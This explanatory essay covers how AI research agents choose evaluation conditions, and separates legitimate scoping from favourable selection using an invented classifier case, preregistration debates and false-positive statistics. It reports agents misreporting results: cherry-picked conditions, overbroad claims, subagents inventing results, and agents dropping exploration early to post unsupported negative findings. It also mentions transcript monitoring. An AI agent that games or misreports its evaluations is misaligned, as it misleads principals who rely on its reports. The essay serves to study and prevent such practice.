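# Legitimate scoping and motivated selection of evaluation conditions by AI agents

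## The choices a research agent makes about its own tests

A research agent is an AI system, running on a language model, that plans, runs and reports on experiments with little human help. Most research agents so far work on AI itself, training small models, trying out changes and measuring whether the changes helped. The agent's principal is the person or organisation that sets its task and relies on what it writes.

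Principals rarely specify every detail of a test. A principal may ask whether a new method is better than an old one and leave the agent to decide what to measure, which data to use, what to compare the method against and how long to run the test. Human researchers make the same decisions, and they are often right to narrow a test, since nobody can try a method on everything. Researchers call it scoping when they limit a test, and the claim they draw from it, to a stated range of conditions. But narrowing a test can also make a weak method look strong, and a reader who has only the final report may be unable to tell whether it did.

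Agents now do a good deal of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that a person gives Claude a broad instruction and supervises while Claude does most of the task. Anthropic took these measurements from its own work records, and added that Claude is not fully autonomous in any area it measured. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes similar findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent part of the autumn inside the company. Staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI assistance, and METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

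### From the question to the report

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the work of such systems into four stages: generating hypotheses, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. The principal first writes a prompt, which may specify some or all of the research question, the hypothesis, the datasets and the measure of success. The agent then reads earlier work, writes code, launches training runs, looks at the results and decides what to try next. At the end it writes a paper or a summary.

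The set-up determines how much of the test an agent designs. In Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), the agent designs very little of it. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), the agent receives a measure of success, proposes a change to some code, trains a model briefly and keeps the change only if the measure improves. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system with the same restriction. Its agent could alter the training parameters but had no access to the evaluation criteria, and it never questioned them.

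Other principals hand over a question and a budget. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and asked them to write a paper worthy of a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 in credits for model use, and computing time for experiments. They had to find their own data, design their own experiments and decide what the results meant. A project in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) is an intermediate case, in which people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment.

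### Twelve conditions, three wins

Suppose a company uses a classifier, a program that sorts incoming texts by topic. The company asks a research agent whether a newly proposed way to train classifiers works better than its current method.

The agent first picks four datasets: customer messages, news articles, court judgments and scientific papers. The customer messages are a sentence or two long, while every text in the other three datasets is at least several hundred words. The agent could just as easily have assembled three collections of short messages and one of court judgments, which might have given a very different overall impression.

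The agent then chooses three metrics, the rules that turn a classifier's answers into a score. Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier sorts correctly. A balanced score averages over topics, so that a rare topic counts as much as a common one. Calibration compares the classifier's confidence in its answers with how often they are right. A classifier can do well on one metric and badly on another. For example, one that never recognises a rare topic may have high accuracy but a low balanced score.

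A score of 84% means little on its own, so the agent also needs a baseline, an existing method for the new one to beat. Here the baseline is the company's current classifier. In other projects the agent might have a dozen candidates to choose from, some strong and some weak. The agent also decides how much effort to put into tuning the baseline. If it spends two days tuning the new method and ten minutes tuning the baseline, the new method may win only because it was tuned more.

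An evaluation condition is one combination of dataset, metric, baseline and settings. An agent with four datasets, three metrics, one baseline and one set of settings has 12 conditions.

A classifier can do well on texts it has already seen by memorising them, so researchers split their data. The classifier learns from one part, the agent uses another to compare versions and adjust settings, and the held-out data stay out of the agent's reach until the final test. In one of their experiments, Luo and colleagues split every dataset into 2,000 examples for training, 500 for adjustment and 1,000 for the final test. The big laboratories also use held-out data. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, says that the company has for years tracked its models mainly by how well they predict text in a held-out dataset. An agent can easily undo this protection by looking at the final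 score, changing its method and running the final test again, which turns the held-out data into more development data.

Training also involves chance. The computer typically starts a classifier off with random numbers and shuffles the examples, and a random seed is the number that fixes this sequence, so that the same seed reproduces the same shuffle. With a different seed the score moves a little, for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the method. Say the new method leads by one point, and scores commonly shift by two points from seed to seed. A single run then tells the company hardly anything. Five seeds per comparison would tell it more and cost five times as much, and it's the agent that decides whether to pay. (An agent that runs five seeds and reports the best one has made matters worse than if it had run only one.)

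The agent also has to decide when to stop. It may stop because it has finished its plan, because the money has run out, or because the latest number looks good. If it stops only when the new method is ahead, the method has several chances to win by luck. Stopping too early can also do damage. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues ran had set aside 42 hours for open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both of their main runs ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent.

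In the example, the agent makes these choices reasonably well. It gives the baseline the same care as the new method, uses five seeds and runs all 12 conditions. The table shows which method scored better in each condition.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Balanced score | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer messages (short) | New method | New method | New method |
| News articles (long) | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
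| Court judgments (long) | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Scientific papers (long) | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |

The new method wins in 3 conditions out of 12, all of them on short texts.

### Two reports on the same results

The last choice is what to write up. The agent could send the company this:

> The new method beat the current classifier on all three metrics for customer messages, but did worse on every metric for news articles, court judgments and scientific papers. The results support the new method for short texts only.

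Or it could send this, with a table of the scores on customer messages underneath:

> The new method outperforms the present classifier on accuracy, balanced score and calibration. We recommend it for sorting text.

Even if every number in the second report is correct, the company would still believe that the new method is better in general, which the agent's own results contradict in nine of 12 conditions. A claim that conflicts with the agent's own record in this way is an overclaim. If the company switches to the new method because of this claim, and most of its texts are long, its sorting will get worse.

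The wording of the task also matters. If the company had only told the agent to find an improvement over the current classifier, the second report would arguably have satisfied the prompt. When a system satisfies the literal instruction but defeats its purpose, researchers call it specification gaming.

The scoped report is much better, but the evidence for its last sentence is fairly weak. Only one of the four datasets contains short texts, and its customer messages differ from court judgments in vocabulary and subject as well as in length. The new method may be good at short texts, or it may be good at customer-service topics such as late deliveries. A careful agent would add that it can't tell which from these 12 conditions.

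### Success signals and traces

One suspected reason an agent would write the second report is the way developers train the underlying models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned high rewards more likely. A success signal is a reward for passing a check or for looking successful to a grader. The check may be a set of automatic tests for a piece of code, and the grader may be a person or another model that reads a research report.

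A grader who sees only the finished report on the new method has no way to know about the nine losses, and so might give the claim of a general gain the higher mark. Over many thousands of attempts, a tendency to write such claims could grow without anyone intending it. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found that most benchmarks for these systems reward finishing the task or giving correct single answers, while only a minority examine whether the research is sound or reproducible. Benchmarks are not training rewards, but developers who want to reward good research face the same difficulty in grading it.

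A grader or principal would have to open the trace to find the nine losses. The trace is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls (commands it issues to other programs), code and outputs. In the example, it would contain all 12 results, the order in which the agent obtained them and possibly some remarks about them. Luo and colleagues found that methodological faults were much easier to detect with access to logs and code than from the finished paper alone.

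Traces are long, however, and people read very few of them. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that one of the company's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Around 50 cases a week reach a human. The system is meant to catch threats and worrying patterns of behaviour, not to check whether a results table is missing nine of its rows.

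### Soundness, honesty and motive

It is tempting to ask simply whether the agent behaved well. That runs together three questions which call for different evidence.

One question is whether the choice was sound. The answer depends on what the principal wanted to know and what the agent could have known when it chose. The conditions must be relevant to the principal's question, the baseline must be fair, and there must be enough data and seeds to support an answer. A competent reviewer can judge all this without considering the agent's motives.

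A reviewer can judge whether the report was honest by comparing it with the trace, checking that its statements match the results and that it discloses any gaps that would change a decision. An excellent experiment can still end in a misleading report, as happened when the 12 conditions were paired with the second write-up.

An agent can also report a poor test honestly. Suppose the agent had tested the new method only on customer messages, with one seed, and had said exactly that. If the company mostly sorts court judgments, the report is honest but the test is nearly useless. Something similar happened in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. The researchers whose questions the agents had worked on rejected both papers, and one of them wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". But the team found no sign in the logs and code that the agents had hidden or misrepresented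 experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents had started with more marketable claims and given them up for negative results. Two papers are a small sample, but they show that poor research decisions and honest reporting can occur together.

Agents can report the same result for different reasons. Suppose three agents each tell the company, "On customer messages, the new method beat the present classifier on all three metrics." The first tested only customer messages because the company had said it handles nothing else. The second ran all 12 conditions, saw the results and reported only the dataset on which the new method won. The third also ran all 12, but a badly written script saved only the results for the first dataset on the list. If news articles had come first, it would have reported three losses.

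The three agents' reports are identical word for word. The company can trust the agent that followed its instructions. The other two left out the same nine results, and both serve a reader who cares about long texts equally badly, but only the agent that kept the row with the best result chose it because it was favourable. To establish that, an investigator needs to know what the agent would have done if a different row had looked best. A single trace may contain a remark that reveals this, but often it won't.

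Even when the harm to the reader is the same, the motive matters because it affects what the agent does next. Repairing the script is enough for the clumsy agent, but the agent that looks for wins will do so again on the next task, with other datasets and metrics, and a repaired script will only give it more results to choose from. Its selective reporting may do no harm for a while. If the company handles only short messages, the favourable row is also the relevant one, and the company loses nothing until the two differ.

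## Legitimate scoping: when narrowing a test is a sound decision

Whether narrowing a test is sound depends partly on what the principal needs to know. It also matters why the agent narrowed the test, what it went on to claim and how much it told the reader. As a working definition, scoping is legitimate when it meets four conditions:

- The agent's reason for narrowing the test does not depend on the results.
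- The agent's claim is no wider than the test.
- The agent discloses the narrowing, including any conditions it discarded.
- The narrowed question is still the one the principal asked.

Suppose the company's prompt says that the classifier will sort only customer messages. The agent drops the news articles, court judgments and scientific papers before any training run. It then reports that the new method won on all three metrics, that this result holds only for customer messages, and that it left out three datasets of long texts because of the company's instruction. This narrowing is legitimate, even though it removes nine of the 12 conditions.

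### One fault at a time

It takes only a small change to this case to break one condition and leave the other three intact.

Say the company asks instead which kind of text, if any, would be best for trying out the new method. The agent runs all 12 conditions, picks customer messages, and explains that it picked them because the new method won there. It lists the nine losses and claims only that the new method did better on this set of messages. Its one fault is that it used the scores to choose what its claim would be about. Part of a winning score is usually luck, so an agent that picks a dataset for its winning score will tend to pick one where the method was lucky. The agent can easily fix this by collecting new customer messages and running the comparison again.

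The agent working for the company that sorts only customer messages could drop the long texts for that reason, disclose it, and still end its report with "The new method is a better way to train text classifiers." Anyone who reads the whole report will notice that one dataset can't support this claim, but a manager who reads only the last line will miss the problem.

Disclosure can fail even when the agent's reasons are good. Suppose the agent writes in its plan, before any run, that only customer messages will count, but an old script runs all four datasets anyway. The agent reports the results for customer messages, claims nothing beyond them and leaves out the nine losses. The company can't check that the agent had its reason before it saw the results. And if the company starts sorting legal documents next year, it won't know that it already has evidence against the new method.

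The last variant concerns the company that mostly sorts court judgments. The agent works out in advance that training on long texts would exceed its budget, tests customer messages instead, and explains this plainly. Only the fourth condition is not met. The agent should have asked for more money or for permission to answer a different question.

A reader can often spot an overly broad claim or a substituted question from the report alone. The reader needs the trace, or a plan the agent filed beforehand, to find an undisclosed loss or a reason the agent made up afterwards.

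### Deciding before the results are in

To preregister a study, researchers post a plan for its design and analysis in a public repository before they see any outcomes. They later report every analysis they planned.

In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) argue for making this standard practice. They distinguish prediction, gathering data to test an idea, from postdiction, coming up with an idea to explain data already seen. Science needs both, but researchers often mistake a postdiction for a prediction. In one example, a biomedical researcher predicts vaguely that a treatment will improve health, measures five outcomes, and decides afterwards that the one that improved was the most relevant. An agent that sees 12 results and then explains why customer messages were always the natural test does much the same thing.

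The argument holds even when researchers act in good faith. People misremember what they expected, and may sincerely believe they predicted a result that surprised them. Readers also need to know how many tests a researcher ran to interpret a p-value, which is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as the observed ones if there were no real effect. Even an honest count may be too low, because a researcher who ran a single test may have chosen it after looking at the data, and would have chosen another if the data had looked different. Gelman and Loken call this the garden of forking paths. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing their analysis before they see the data.

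An agent comparing two methods mainly needs to fix its analysis in advance. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, a reply to Nosek and colleagues, points out that registering a prediction clarifies how a researcher arrived at a hypothesis, while registering an analysis plan clarifies how the evidence was produced. The agent can commit to 12 conditions, five seeds and a rule for declaring a winner even if it has no idea which method will win.

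The evidence that preregistration works is weaker than the argument for it. Nosek and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet enough experimental evidence that it makes findings more reproducible. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered group did not contain fewer positive results, although it should have if preregistration curbed selective reporting. Because the paper compared existing studies and was not a controlled experiment, other differences between the groups may have masked an effect.

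Plans can also fail to anticipate problems. Nosek and colleagues describe a researcher who registers a study of 100 infants but recruits only 60, some of whom fall asleep, which her plan has no rule for. Nosek and colleagues think she should change the plan and explain why, so that readers can judge each change against the original.

*When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) lists five circumstances in which researchers may need to deviate from their plan: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the discovery that a supporting hypothesis is false. A deviation can make a test weaker or stronger. If the agent finds that half of its scientific papers are blank files, removing them improves the test. But if it looks for blank files only after the new method has lost on scientific papers, it is choosing which faults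 to look for based on the result.

To prevent this, Nosek and colleagues suggest registering a decision tree that sets out in advance what the researcher will do if an assumption fails. They also suggest scrambling part of the data so that the researcher can deal with odd values without learning the outcome. Agents could easily adopt both methods. For example, an agent could decide which files to remove while another program withholds all the scores.

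Human researchers commonly deviate from their preregistered plans. Rubin (2024) collects estimates from several fields in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*. In psychology, between 59% and 93% of preregistered studies deviated from their plans at least once, and the average across five fields was around three-quarters. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting deviations, says that most deviations in psychology are either unreported or not reported systematically.

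### Showing the reader everything

Rubin, a psychologist at Durham University, thinks advocates of preregistration care too much about when researchers chose their hypotheses and analyses. In *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020), he argues that readers don't need to know what a researcher planned if the researcher gives clear reasons for the hypotheses and analyses, makes the data, materials and code public, and shows that the conclusions hold up under other reasonable analyses.

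The running example shows why this is appealing. The company has all 12 results, the code and the texts, and these are the same whether the agent thought of short texts on Monday or on Thursday. The timing also doesn't affect whether the new method is better on customer messages.

Rubin's later paper backs this up with an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper measured the severity of a test by a ratio:

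severity = p(e | h and b) / p(e | b)

A test is severe if the evidence is much more probable given the hypothesis and background knowledge than given the background knowledge alone. Severity in this sense does not depend on how the researcher chose the evidence or the hypothesis, and Popper thought that private motives had no place in judging a test. He expected other scientists, with biases of their own, to criticise the public claim.

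However, an agent's favourable row can still be weak evidence by this standard, even if nobody selected it. Popper also required the evidence to be improbable on background knowledge alone, with a probability well below one half. If the company starts out with no idea which method is better, a bare win on customer messages has a probability of about one half. Since the numerator of the ratio can't exceed 1, the severity can't exceed about 2.

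A more practical difficulty is that good reasons are easy to produce. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. One agent had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. Both had to make defensible choices about which people to include, which other factors to adjust for and how to construct the outcome.

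Both agents succeeded. The first found that each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 points lower, p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no change (p = 0.855). Someone who read only one of the reports would have found a plausible rationale for every decision in it.

The two results conflict less than they seem, though. The second agent gave its estimate per single nanomole. On the first agent's scale, the second agent's confidence interval runs from 0.05 points lower to 0.06 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had found an analysis too imprecise to detect the effect, and it could present that as no effect.

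The experiment was small, and its agents were instructed to reach a particular answer, so it can't show how often agents do this unprompted. It does show that a plausible reason for narrowing a test is poor evidence that the narrowing was sound. Rubin, in fairness, asks for more than a plausible reason. He also wants a demonstration that the result survives other reasonable analyses, which would have exposed both agents. But an agent that also picks the alternative analyses can pick ones that favor its result, so somebody else needs to choose them, or at least check the choice.

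### Whether the method could have failed

The philosopher Deborah Mayo defines severity differently from Popper. For her, a claim passes a severe test if the method would very probably have produced a worse result had the claim been false. Severity depends on the whole procedure, including any searching the researcher did.

On this account, deciding early is useful because it usually makes a test more severe, and a late decision is fine if it doesn't make the test less severe. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, gives the example of an investigator who searches a full database for a match with a criminal's DNA. The investigator has no suspect before the search, but if false matches and missed matches are both extremely rare, a match is strong evidence, because an innocent person would almost certainly not have matched.

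Searching through datasets for a win is usually a different matter. When scores shift by two points from seed to seed, a method with no real advantage could easily take a one-point lead on one dataset out of four. But if the new method leads by 15 points on customer messages, luck is a very poor explanation, and it hardly matters that the agent chose the dataset afterwards. (Even a 15-point lead on one set of customer messages says little about other short texts.)

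Statisticians who follow the likelihood principle, including many Bayesians, hold that the same data carry the same evidence whatever the researcher had planned. If an agent stops training runs when the new method is ahead, they would read the final scores as if it had fixed the number of runs in advance. Mayo replies that stopping this way raises the chance of a wrong conclusion, even though their reading of the evidence stays the same. A company deciding whether to rely on an agent over many tasks has good reason to care about that chance.

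Rubin raises a harder problem, using a case from Mayo's own work with the statistician David Cox. A researcher plans to analyse some measurements as they stand but decides, after looking at them, to analyse their logarithms. Readers should discount the result if she switched because the logarithms made it more impressive, but they needn't if she switched because the logarithms fitted the assumptions of the test better. If the logarithms did both, readers have to know why she switched before they can say how severe the test was.

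He makes a similar objection to plans that allow deviations. A researcher who is willing to change the analysis whenever a sample is surprising would, over many samples, use an unknown number of different tests, so nobody could calculate how often the procedure would go wrong. Lakens answers that other researchers can check which alternative analyses were defensible and what results they give. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* adds that a researcher who sticks to a faulty plan may also make an invalid inference.

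Severity explains more cases than either timing or disclosure does, because it accounts for why a late choice usually weakens the evidence and why it sometimes doesn't. But a company can't estimate severity from a results table alone. It also needs the dated plan and the discarded results, so the conditions on timing and disclosure are worth keeping. A severe test can still test the wrong thing. This matters more for an agent working on somebody else's question than in arguments about human science, where researchers mostly choose their own.

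### Working rules in psychology and medicine

In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of "constraints on generality", explaining which people, materials and procedures the authors expect their finding to hold for, and why. For the classifier, such a statement might read: "We expect this result to hold for customer messages of one or two sentences. We have no evidence about other kinds of short text." This commits the authors to a boundary, so a later study that stays inside it and fails to find the effect counts against their finding.

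Researchers running a clinical trial normally name its outcomes in advance, such as survival after a year or the number of days in hospital. *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* describes outcome switching, in which researchers replace a planned outcome with one that gives a more appealing result. The CONSORT guidelines, which many medical journals ask authors to follow, allow changes to outcomes after a trial has begun but require authors to report them and give the reasons. For example, a hospital might stop recording a planned measurement, so the researchers would have to use another.

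Such a rule achieves little unless somebody compares the plan with the paper. The COMPare project did this for published trials, and Nosek and colleagues cite it as evidence that registration lets outsiders detect and possibly correct selective reporting. Rubin cites a later meta-analysis of 1,113 studies, mostly clinical trials, in which between 41% and 75% had at least one discrepancy between planned and published outcomes. That range doesn't show how many of the changes had good reasons.

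Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, whose work Nosek and colleagues summarise, found that 40% of the published papers in their sample of preregistered studies failed to report at least one experimental condition, and 70% failed to report at least one outcome. The papers reported 96% of the consistently significant findings but left out 65% of the null effects. Random forgetfulness would not produce a gap that large. Each study had a public plan that anyone could have checked.

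### Two agents that narrowed their claims

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is a harder case than any of the invented ones. Two agents each wrote a paper on the research question of an unpublished study. They concealed nothing and narrowed their claims when reviewers objected, but the researchers who had posed the questions scored the papers only 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The first had to find out whether a language model's persona (its stable patterns of behaviour) breaks down into separate traits that developers can measure and control by adjusting the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The second had to design an alarm that would go off when new data made a model materially less accurate. The alarm was for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, and it had to use some property specific to that type.

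For the persona question, the agent picked five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. An AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper complained that the traits were hand-picked to barely overlap, and called them "the friendliest possible case". The task was partly to find out whether traits are independent, and an agent that starts with five unrelated traits is likely to find that they are. David Africa, one of the researchers who had posed the question, also thought the traits looked hand-picked. He added that the results did not extend when the agent went from five traits to ten.

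He suspected that the agent had chosen the five traits after the fact. But if it had chosen them before seeing any results, a preregistered plan would have listed the same five, and the paper disclosed which ones it used. The fault shows up only when one asks Mayo's question, because these traits would probably have looked independent even if most traits are not.

Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they could describe the paper as "honest". Some of this was good practice. When the persona agent compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, the result overturned its headline claim, and the agent conceded this in the final paper. But Africa observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each ...".

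An agent can make almost any claim true by narrowing it enough. Each narrowing brought the claim closer to the evidence, as the second of the four conditions requires, but also further from the researchers' question. Running a stronger test would have been a better response to some of the criticism.

The agent working on the alarm made the opposite mistake as well. It tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and then argued that no such alarm was possible. Viet Nguyen, who had posed the question, called this "a huge leap". The agent's AI reviewer had also objected that six failed attempts don't establish that nothing would work. Nguyen praised the paper's honesty and its thorough account of its limitations, but neither of these narrowed the main claim.

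The persona agent used just over a third of its budget for model use, and the alarm agent used about 40%, so neither was short of money. An agent with a small budget could defend much of this narrowing, since hand-picked traits are cheap to test and six approaches may be all it can afford. The agents also had time left. When the alarm agent gave up on its sixth approach, the original deadline was 110 hours away. One of the two agents declared its project complete with seven hours left, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learn from text by people, who work far more slowly.

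The team repeated the alarm task with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the opposite problem. It spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate solution only when the money was nearly gone. It had registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, but its experiments were also too small. It could truthfully have said that it lacked the money for a better test, but its own spending decisions had caused the shortage. When an agent cites limited resources to justify narrowing a test, the principal should check what it spent and when.

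Before the experiment, seven of 11 collaborators expected the agents to cherry-pick results or to try analyses until one looked significant. The team found no significant reward hacking (specification gaming aimed at a score). Subagents, which are helpers started by the main agent, invented or misrepresented a result five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers, and it caught all five cases.

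Some of the collaborators partly disagreed with this verdict, arguing that settling on a negative result so early was itself similar to reward hacking. It doesn't meet the team's definition, which requires an agent to deceive its reviewer into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result, because these agents were rejected repeatedly. But the set-up required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had no answer yet. A negative result from a few small tests was probably the defensible paper that took the least work. The team could not agree on why the agents stopped exploring. Some members blamed a lack of creativity or judgment, and others blamed a tendency to get locked into an early conclusion.

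## Favourable selection: how reporting the best condition distorts evidence

Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden experiments in their agents' logs. But an agent can mislead its principal without meaning to hide anything, by running many comparisons and writing up the one that came out best. Favourable selection means reporting the conditions that look best after the results are known, whatever the cause. The distortion is the same with or without a motive, and its size is fairly easy to calculate.

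### The best of 12

Suppose the new way to train classifiers is exactly as good as the company's current one. In each condition the agent measures a gain, which is the new method's score minus the current classifier's. The true gain is zero in every condition, but the measured gain varies with the random seeds and the choice of test texts. Say this noise has a standard deviation of one point, so about two-thirds of the measured gains fall within a point of zero.

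The agent checks each gain with a significance test at the 5% level. When there is no real gain, such a test wrongly favours the new method one time in 20. The chance of avoiding this false positive is 0.95 in a single condition. If the 12 conditions are independent, the chance of avoiding it in all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself 12 times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

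The agent therefore has almost even odds of finding a "significant" improvement somewhere, although the method improves nothing.

The best condition also shows a respectable gain. If the noise follows a bell curve, the largest of 12 independent measurements averages about 1.6 points above zero. The table gives the same two figures for other numbers of conditions.

| Independent conditions | Chance of at least one false positive | Average gain in the best condition |
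|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points |
| 12 | 46% | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3.2 points |

An agent that can run 1,000 variants of an analysis overnight is almost certain to find a false positive, but the false gain only doubles between 12 conditions and 1,000.

If the agent skips the significance test and just counts wins, the evidence is even weaker. A method with no advantage wins each condition about half the time, so it has a 98% chance of winning at least three of 12 independent conditions.

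The 12 conditions in the example are correlated, however, because the agent computes all three metrics from the same classifier's answers to the same texts. A lucky set of customer messages will therefore tend to raise all three. If every pair of conditions had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a false positive would fall from 46% to about 27%, and the average best gain would fall from 1.6 points to about 1.2. If all 12 were perfectly correlated, the agent would in effect have a single test, with a 5% chance of a false positive and an average gain of zero.

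Correlation between metrics can also make a lucky result look more convincing. If accuracy, balanced score and calibration always favoured the same method on a given dataset, a win on all three would be one piece of evidence rather than three. The results table would then contain four independent results, one for each dataset, and a method with no advantage would win on all three metrics on at least one dataset 94% of the time.

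### What a fresh test removes

The best condition's lead is probably partly luck, so the agent needs to repeat the comparison on new customer messages. Chance is as likely to lower the new result as to raise it, so the average gain of a useless method returns to zero and the chance of a false positive returns to 5%.

The agent should retrain with new seeds as well as test on new messages. Otherwise it may be retesting one trained copy that got a lucky seed. Such a copy is a better classifier, but that doesn't show that the training method is better.

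A real advantage persists on retest, though it is usually smaller. Suppose the true gains average zero but vary across conditions with a standard deviation of one point, the same as the noise. The best of 12 conditions will show a gain of about 2.3 points, and about half of that will remain on fresh data. The agent's search has found something useful, and the company would be wrong only if it expected the full 2.3 points.

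### Small liberties add up

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated what happens when researchers make several flexible choices at once. They generated random data 15,000 times for groups of 20 imaginary participants, with no real difference between the groups, and counted how often a researcher could find at least one result significant at the 5% level.

| Liberty the researcher takes | False positives |
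|---|---|
| Choosing between two related outcomes or their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Choosing whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Running three groups and choosing which to report | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Each of these has a counterpart for the agent. It can choose between accuracy and balanced score, run more seeds when five don't settle the matter, adjust for text length or drop a dataset. None of these choices looks like cheating, and each may be right in a particular case. The simulated researcher gets to 60.7% by trying all the combinations and keeping whichever works. (The figure is not an estimate of how many published findings are false, since it assumes that there is never a real effect and that the researcher uses every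 liberty.)

In another simulation, researchers started with 10 participants per group and tested for an effect each time they added more to both groups. They stopped when the result was significant or each group had 50 participants. They found a false effect 22% of the time.

Simmons and his co-authors also ran an experiment to show how persuasive the result can be. They reported that students became nearly a year and a half younger after listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles, compared with students who heard another song (p = 0.040). The participants, data and statistics were all genuine. But the first write-up left out a third group, who had heard a children's song, a long list of other questions the students had answered, and the fact that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every 10 participants. Without an adjustment for the age of each student's father,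 the p-value was 0.33.

Machine learning tests often have thousands of examples, whereas this experiment had a few dozen students. A bigger test set reduces noise, which makes false gains smaller, but the rate of false positives stays the same because a significance test at the 5% level already accounts for sample size.

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) groups the field's questionable practices into contamination, where information about the test leaks into the model; cherry-picking, where researchers choose conditions that favour their method; and misreporting, where the write-up gives a false picture of the work. Cherry-picking can affect either side of a comparison. An agent might favour the new method by trying it with 20 different training lengths and reporting the best, or weaken the baseline by leaving the company's classifier on its default settings.

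Retesting on new data removes the lucky part of the score at the best training length, but it doesn't expose the poorly tuned baseline. That baseline will lose again because, as tuned, it really is worse than the new method, so the retest will make the unfair comparison look more reliable. Finding the fault requires tuning the baseline properly.

### One analysis can be enough

An agent that runs only one significance test can still have a high chance of a false positive if it chooses what to test after seeing the results. Suppose it looks at the 12 gains, sees that the largest is on customer messages and tests only that one. The largest gain passes whenever any of the 12 would have passed, so the chance of a false positive is still 46%.

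*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) writes a test T as a function of the data y and the researcher's choices φ, which include what to exclude, what to adjust for and which comparison to make. A researcher who fixes those choices in advance computes T(y; φ). One who tries many and reports the best computes T(y; φ_best(y)). Gelman and Loken think that most researchers compute a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but make choices that depend on the data, so other data would have led them to another test.

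Such researchers may feel that they had no choice. Gelman and Loken discuss a study that reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink shirts at peak fertility. The researchers combined the two colours and said, truthfully as far as Gelman and Loken know, that they had set out to test one specific idea. But an effect for red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the idea. The researchers compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a study of voting in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and also found a significant effect. Each choice was reasonable, and each gave the researchers another way to find support for their idea.

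An agent that attributes a gain on customer messages to their length might have attributed it to formal language if the gain had appeared on court judgments instead. In either case, its trace would show one test and one sensible reason.

A p-value is a statement about other data that could have turned up. Gelman and Loken therefore consider what researchers would have done with other data, though they accept that criticising people on this basis is odd and may seem unfair. They have some sympathy with researchers who reply that a paper should report what was found, but add that these researchers can then no longer claim that a result like theirs would occur less than 5% of the time by chance.

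They also describe a team that retested its own finding. Nosek and two colleagues had found a large, significant relationship between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. The team then collected a large new sample and fixed the analysis in advance. They estimated that the new study had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but it found no significant effect (p = 0.59).

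### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians who follow the likelihood principle reject this concern with data that could have been observed but weren't. *Beautiful Probability* repeats an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes in which two medical researchers test the same treatment. One decided beforehand to stop after 100 patients. The other had staked his reputation on the treatment and planned to continue until the cure rate was definitely above 60%. Both stopped at 100 patients with 70 cures. Jaynes asks whether we should draw different conclusions from the two experiments, given that the numbers of patients and cures are the same. Rouder (2014) quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who called a researcher's decision to keep sampling until the evidence is strong enough "irrelevant to a Bayesian".

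*"Intentions" is the new code word for "error probabilities"* (2015) argues that readers who look only at how probable the data are under each hypothesis lose the information about cherry-picking.

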